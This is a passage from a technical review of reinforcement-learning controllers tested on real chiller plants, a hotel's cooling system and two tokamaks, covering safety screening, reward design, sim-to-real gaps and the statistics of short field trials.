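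1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that obeyed 59 fixed rules about actions.
2. It discarded any combination that the networks predicted would bring a measurement too close to its limit.
3. It chose one of the remaining combinations, usually the one with the best energy score.

How close was too close depended on how much the ten networks disagreed. If $\mu$ is their average prediction, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of their predictions and $u$ an upper limit, an action passed when

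$$\mu + \sigma \le u$$

If the water may not exceed 45 °F, an action with a predicted maximum of 44.6 °F and a spread of 0.3 °F passes, because the sum is 44.9 °F. An action with a lower prediction of 44.2 °F but a spread of 1.0 °F fails, because the sum is 45.2 °F. The energy score also penalised disagreement among the networks. On 5% of steps, however, the software favoured actions whose energy use the networks disagreed about, to collect data on settings for which it had little.

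Luo and colleagues found it "very hard to elicit specific penalty values", although a penalty for each violation would have been simpler and small violations were acceptable. Facility managers could recognise a violation, but they had never had to assign a penalty to one or list every possible case in advance. A strict limit on future measurements was also impossible, because these depend partly on weather and other things the controller can't predict perfectly. The screening therefore keeps the plant within its limits only if the predictions are right. If no action passed, or a violation exceeded a set tolerance, the plant returned to Trane's rules until an operator switched the learned controller back on.

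Luo and colleagues call the 50 measurements a "state", but note in a footnote that the system is not necessarily Markov with respect to them. It may not be Markov partly because the building's own safety checks could change an action before it reached the equipment. Their method relies less on the Markov property than Q-learning does, because it fits each prediction to the power and temperatures that followed, not to an existing estimate of the next state's value. If the measurements leave out relevant information, the predictions still average over situations that the measurements don't distinguish.

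With a 15-minute horizon, this controller could not have learned to cool a building at night to prepare for the next afternoon. Its savings are therefore better evidence for short-range prediction with a careful search than for long-range planning by reinforcement learning.

### Faults that engineers had to fix

At first, the networks' predictions often didn't depend on the actions at all. Trane's rules had used many of the same settings throughout the records, so the networks could predict energy use from the other measurements alone. Their prediction error was low, but they were useless for choosing between actions.

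The team detected this with a few dozen tests based on physics and past data. At low load, for example, running one chiller instead of two should reduce the predicted energy use. To pass these tests, the engineers chose 50 of the 176 measurements by hand as inputs, and sometimes accepted a larger overall prediction error. Adding inputs can restore missing state. But a month of operation gave only about 10,000 examples, and with so little data, extra inputs made it harder to learn what the actions did.

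Even then, the networks did not learn how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use. The team solved this by training only on data from the learned controller's operation, leaving out about ten times as much data from Trane's rules.

Other actions had effects that lasted too long for the networks to predict. A chiller could switch on or off at most once every two hours, so the decision to stop one depended on whether the others would be enough for the next two hours, which couldn't be determined from a 15-minute forecast. The engineers wrote rules by hand for the number of chillers. They also excluded the chillers' starting order from the learned controller's actions because it could change only every few weeks.

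The constraints also needed changes. Some conflicted with each other, leaving the software with no permitted action. Others prevented the learned controller from taking useful actions that Trane's rule-based controller took. The team found these cases by comparing the two controllers' decisions and relaxed the limits.

Sensors got stuck, dropped out or drifted. In one case, a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the main sensor on the supply pipe. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which gave 45 °F at the main sensor, exactly the limit. This is a useful correction if the main sensor is accurate, but if the main sensor reads low, the building gets warmer water than the managers intended and the reward would not reflect the error.

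The savings therefore came from both the learned controller and the engineers who kept correcting it. Luo and colleagues could not measure how much each fix helped, because each comparison would have needed its own long trial.

### Hot rooms and open valves

Ali and colleagues met a related problem in the hotel before their controller had operated any valves. The simulator for the controller's first generation based each prediction on what had followed the seven most similar moments in the hotel's records.

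The hotel's existing PI controller opens a valve because a room is hot, so open valves and hot rooms occur together in the records. For some units, the simulator reproduced this correlation instead of the valve's cooling effect. For most of the units that control room temperature directly, the simulated valve had no effect.

For example, suppose the records contain two moments when a room was at 25 °C. In one, the room was full of people, the valve was 80% open and the temperature rose by 0.2 degrees. In the other, the room was empty, the valve was 30% open and the temperature fell by 0.1 degrees. If the number of people is not among the inputs, a lookup based on these moments predicts that opening the valve warms the room. A policy trained on that prediction would learn to close the valve when the room is too hot.

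Ali and colleagues added physical corrections for each unit, and the energy correction reduced the error in six-hour forecasts to about a sixth of its previous value. But policies trained from scratch kept moving into conditions that the records did not cover, where the simulator had little data to support its predictions. Every remedy that worked moved the policy back towards recorded behaviour, where a simulator was unnecessary. In one run, a return estimate fell to −34,000. With a discount factor of 0.98, that would require an average reward of −680 per step forever, but the comfort term can subtract at most 0.4.

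The second generation learns from the building's recorded transitions instead. Every night it updates the policy on a small computer in the hotel, then scores the new version on data from Sundays left out of training. A penalty keeps the new policy close to the one already in use. When the team replayed 60 days of records without the extra safeguards, the policy's valve positions drifted 49 to 90 percentage points away from the existing controller's.

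Recorded transitions show what happened, but a learner can misread cause and effect in them if its inputs omit something that affected both the valve and the room, such as the crowd in the example. This qualifies Ali and colleagues' description of the transitions as always correct about cause and effect. The chiller networks that ignored their own actions had also learned from real records. Keeping the new policy close to the old one limits the harm from such mistakes, but it also limits how much the new policy can improve.

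### What shadow mode can show

Both generations of the policy have run only in shadow mode. The live results from the 104 units come from the first generation, which no longer learns. Ali and colleagues have not yet released live results for the second.

The policy generally recommends more cooling for warmer rooms (correlation 0.55). Its commands jump between extremes for fan-coil units serving single rooms, a type missing from its training. The fans in these units were off 23% of the time, although the training records showed them as always on. The energy meter needs repair, so the policy receives no energy readings.

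Finding such faults before the policy controls anything is useful. But the existing controller produced every temperature measured during the test, so the results can't show that the policy improves comfort or saves energy.

Statistics can sometimes estimate how a new policy would have performed from an old controller's records. The basic method gives more weight to recorded runs that the new policy was likely to produce:

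$$\hat J(\pi) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} G_m \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(u_t \mid x_t)}{\pi_\beta(u_t \mid x_t)}$$

Here $G_m$ is the return of recorded run $m$, $\pi$ is the new policy, $\pi_\beta$ is the old controller, and each fraction is the ratio of their probabilities of choosing the recorded action $u_t$ in state $x_t$. Bloor and colleagues point out that most industrial controllers always choose the same action in the same state. If the new policy would never choose that action, the whole run gets zero weight. The method therefore provides no information about the decisions that the new policy would change. The hotel will need an active trial, and Ali and colleagues plan one with alternating days.

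### Turning a plasma's shape into a reward

A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion device that uses magnetic fields to confine plasma, a hot, electrically charged gas. At the TCV tokamak in Lausanne, a controller has to adjust 19 coil circuits 10,000 times a second. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), Tracey, Michi and colleagues tried to improve a learned controller that had run on the machine in experiments published in 2022. Their policies received 92 magnetic and electrical measurements and a list of targets. The policies were trained in a simulator and then ran on the real machine without further learning.

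The reward compares the simulated plasma with its targets, including 32 points on its boundary. Each error $x$ becomes a score between 0 and 1:

$$r = \min\left(1,\ \frac{2}{1 + 19^{(x-g)/(b-g)}}\right)$$

An error of $g$ ("good") or less scores 1, and an error of $b$ ("bad") scores 0.1. A weighted average then combines the scores:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,r_i\,e^{\alpha r_i}}{\sum_i w_i\,e^{\alpha r_i}}$$

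The weights $w_i$ set each score's importance. A negative $\alpha$ gives extra influence to the lowest scores. With equal weights and $\alpha = -5$, scores of 1 and 0.2 combine to 0.21, while their plain average is 0.6. Like the multiplied reward for the quadrotor, this formula makes it hard for a policy to make up for neglecting one objective by doing well on another.

The original settings for the boundary were $g$ = 0.5 cm and $b$ = 5 cm, so reducing an error below 0.5 cm earned no extra reward. In a simulated task that only required holding a simple shape, the average error was 0.57 cm. Tracey and colleagues changed the settings to $g$ = 0 cm and $b$ = 2.5 cm. With these settings, reducing an error from 0.5 to 0.2 cm raises the score from 0.71 to 0.88. The average error dropped to 0.20 cm.

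The stricter reward failed on a harder task, in which the controller had to bring together the two X-points of a "snowflake" plasma. X-points are places where the magnetic field that shapes the plasma cancels out. An error of 5 cm scores 0.1 under the original settings but about 0.006 under the strict ones, so a policy that starts far from the target gets almost no guidance. The table shows the simulated results, averaged over five training runs.

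| Training for the snowflake task | X-point error (cm) |
|---|---|
| Original reward | 0.67 |
| Strict reward from the start | 1.20 |
| Original reward, then more training with it | 0.54 |
| Original reward, then strict reward | 0.29 |

About a third of the improvement from 0.67 to 0.29 cm could have come from extra training alone. The rest appears to come from changing the reward once the policy could roughly do the task.

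### Small errors that persisted

The 2022 controllers also tended to hold the plasma current slightly off target. Their networks had no memory, so each command depended only on the present inputs.

If staying on target takes a constant 1 unit of extra voltage and the controller applies 10 times the present error, it settles at an error of 0.1, because any smaller error would produce too little voltage. The integral term of a PI controller would remove this error. In the tokamak, the voltage needed depends partly on the plasma's resistance, which the simulator varied from run to run. The policy did not receive the resistance as an input, but past errors contain information about it.

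Tracey and colleagues therefore gave the network the average error since the start of the run:

$$\bar e_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} e_i$$

The researchers considered a recurrent network, which could learn to keep a running total of the error itself, but thought it more likely to overfit the simulator. An average of the error also stays in a range that a network can handle easily. Unlike an integral, it doesn't keep growing while a constant error remains, so it doesn't guarantee that the error will disappear. In simulation, three policies given this average had much smaller current errors than three without it, but slightly larger shape errors. The paper does not report a separate test of the average on the real tokamak.

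### From the simulator to real plasma

The new rewards were tested on the real machine. The table compares each policy's performance in simulation with its performance in a single experiment, or shot, on TCV.

| Task | Controller | Error in simulation (cm) | Error on TCV (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a shape | Earlier policy | 0.69 | 1.21 |
| Hold a shape | Updated training, original reward | 0.35 | 0.70 |
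| Hold a shape | Updated training, strict reward | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| Snowflake X-points | Earlier policy | 3.46 | 3.66 |
| Snowflake X-points | Original, then strict reward | 0.27 | 1.74 |

In the shape-holding task, the strict reward halved the error in simulation but gave a 24% larger error on the real plasma. Tracey and colleagues suspect that the plasma's resistance was near the edge of the range used in training. Each policy was tested in one shot, so the difference could also be due to chance.

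In the snowflake experiment, the strict reward cut the real X-point error by 52% according to these figures, although the paper's text gives 59.7%. The policy brought the X-points from 34 cm apart to 6.7 cm apart. The plasma then began to oscillate vertically, and 0.58 seconds after the policy took over, control failed and the plasma collapsed. The 1.74 cm error covers only the time before the collapse. A measure that stops at failure has the same weakness as a training reward whose penalties stop at a crash, so the improvement in accuracy has to be considered together with the collapse.

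To save time, Tracey and colleagues also divided long simulated runs into shorter pieces and reset the coil currents at the start of each. With three pieces, training on one task took about 10 hours instead of 40. A policy could have exploited the resets by learning to drive the currents towards their limits before the next piece began. They found no sign of this in simulation or in a test on TCV, probably because part of the training still used complete runs.

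### A second tokamak

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) tested learned controllers on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. Their reward scores the plasma's boundary, centre and X-point using the same formulas, with $g$ = 0 and $b$ = 8 cm.

The task is treated as a POMDP because measurements of the plasma's temperature and pressure are rarely available in real time. The policy receives only noisy magnetic readings and coil currents. The network that estimates returns is needed only during training, so it can also receive exact readings and the simulated plasma's shape and rates of change. This made training about twice as fast and led to a higher reward, but the policy still gets no extra information when it runs.

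In the simulator used for the first controllers, the plasma cooled during each run, so the policies mostly trained at low pressure. On DIII-D, their boundary errors stayed below 2 cm at low pressure and grew as extra heating raised the pressure. In one shot with more heating than the reference case, the plasma's outer edge moved significantly closer to the wall.

For the next controllers, Subbotin and colleagues kept the pressure constant within each simulated run but varied it widely between runs. With these controllers, the errors no longer grew with heating in the conditions tested. Over 11 shots, one of them kept the average boundary error below 1.2 cm in most cases. The X-point was usually within about 0.4 cm of its target horizontally, but about 4 cm off vertically.

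The reward gives an X-point error of 4 cm a score of only 0.37, so a missing penalty doesn't explain that vertical error. Subbotin and colleagues attribute it to electric current near the plasma's edge, whose exact distribution the training did not control. On both tokamaks, differences between simulated and real plasma seem to have limited accuracy more than the reward did. The papers compare the policies with their targets or with earlier learned policies, so the results don't show whether a conventional controller would have done better on the same shots.

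### How few studies reach real plants

Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite a 2020 review by Wang and Hong, which found that only 11% of studies on reinforcement learning for building control had used a real building. The review predates the chiller trials, and the share may have changed since. Luo and colleagues found that most earlier work on heating and cooling had been done only in simulation. The exceptions they list are one room in an office building, one floor of another, and the hot-water tanks and heat pumps of 20 houses.

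In the process industries, Bloor and colleagues describe a persistent gap between successful simulations and industrial use, which they think may be due to the amount of data that many algorithms need. They mention two controllers that reached real equipment:

- One regulates acidity in open photobioreactors, which grow microorganisms in light. It first learned from the behaviour of a PID controller and then updated its policy daily.
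- The other controls temperatures in an industrial distillation column, after training on records of past operation.

Both began with data from existing operation, so neither had to start by taking random actions on the plant. The power-grid controllers described earlier ran only in simulation.

A learned controller's results can also look very different depending on which controller it is compared with. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a learned controller for a building whose structure stores heat. In simulation, it used 29% more energy than ideal MPC. Over two months in the real building, it controlled temperature 68% better than the best rule-based controller without using more energy. These results can both be true because beating a set of rules is easier than matching a controller with an ideal model.

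### Short trials and unpublished failures

*Building2Building* (2026) cites a 2025 review of more than 100 field deployments in building control that found inconsistent savings and limited reporting of integration costs. If successful trials are more likely to be published, the available reports will overstate the typical saving. Short trials worsen this bias because their results vary more by chance.

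Ali and colleagues calculated that their hotel trial would have to run for about four weeks to measure a 10% saving to within five percentage points at 68% confidence. Measuring a 5% saving to within 2.5 points would take about four months. Raising the confidence to 95% would make either trial almost four times as long.

If 20 teams each ran a four-week trial of a controller that saves nothing, with this amount of random error, about three would measure a saving of more than 5% by chance. Their measured savings would average around 7.6%. If only those teams published, readers would find three successes and no failures. In trials four times as long, only about one in 44 such controllers would pass the same threshold.

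Savings estimates can be biased as well as noisy. At a second hotel, Ali and colleagues built a formula to predict how much energy the building would use under its existing controller. Over one 43-day test, the formula was biased by almost 8%, because the hotel was using more energy for the same weather than a year earlier. A bias of that size could hide a saving like the one at the chiller plants, or make one appear where there was none. Alternating the controllers daily largely avoids this problem, because a gradual change in the building affects both.

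A short trial can't reveal the effects of slow changes such as fouling. A three-month trial may cover only part of the time between cleanings of a chiller's heat exchangers, and a plasma shot lasts seconds.

The reports include failures, such as the collapsed snowflake plasma and the hotel simulator that the team abandoned. At the chiller plants, engineers found some data faults only after the system had switched from the learned controller back to Trane's rules. Such switches can also distort a comparison. If a plant returns to its old controller whenever the new one performs badly, and the analysis leaves out those hours, it counts only the hours in which the new controller performed acceptably. An owner deciding whether to install a learned controller would need to know how often the plant switched back and how much engineering time the repairs took, as well as the energy saved.
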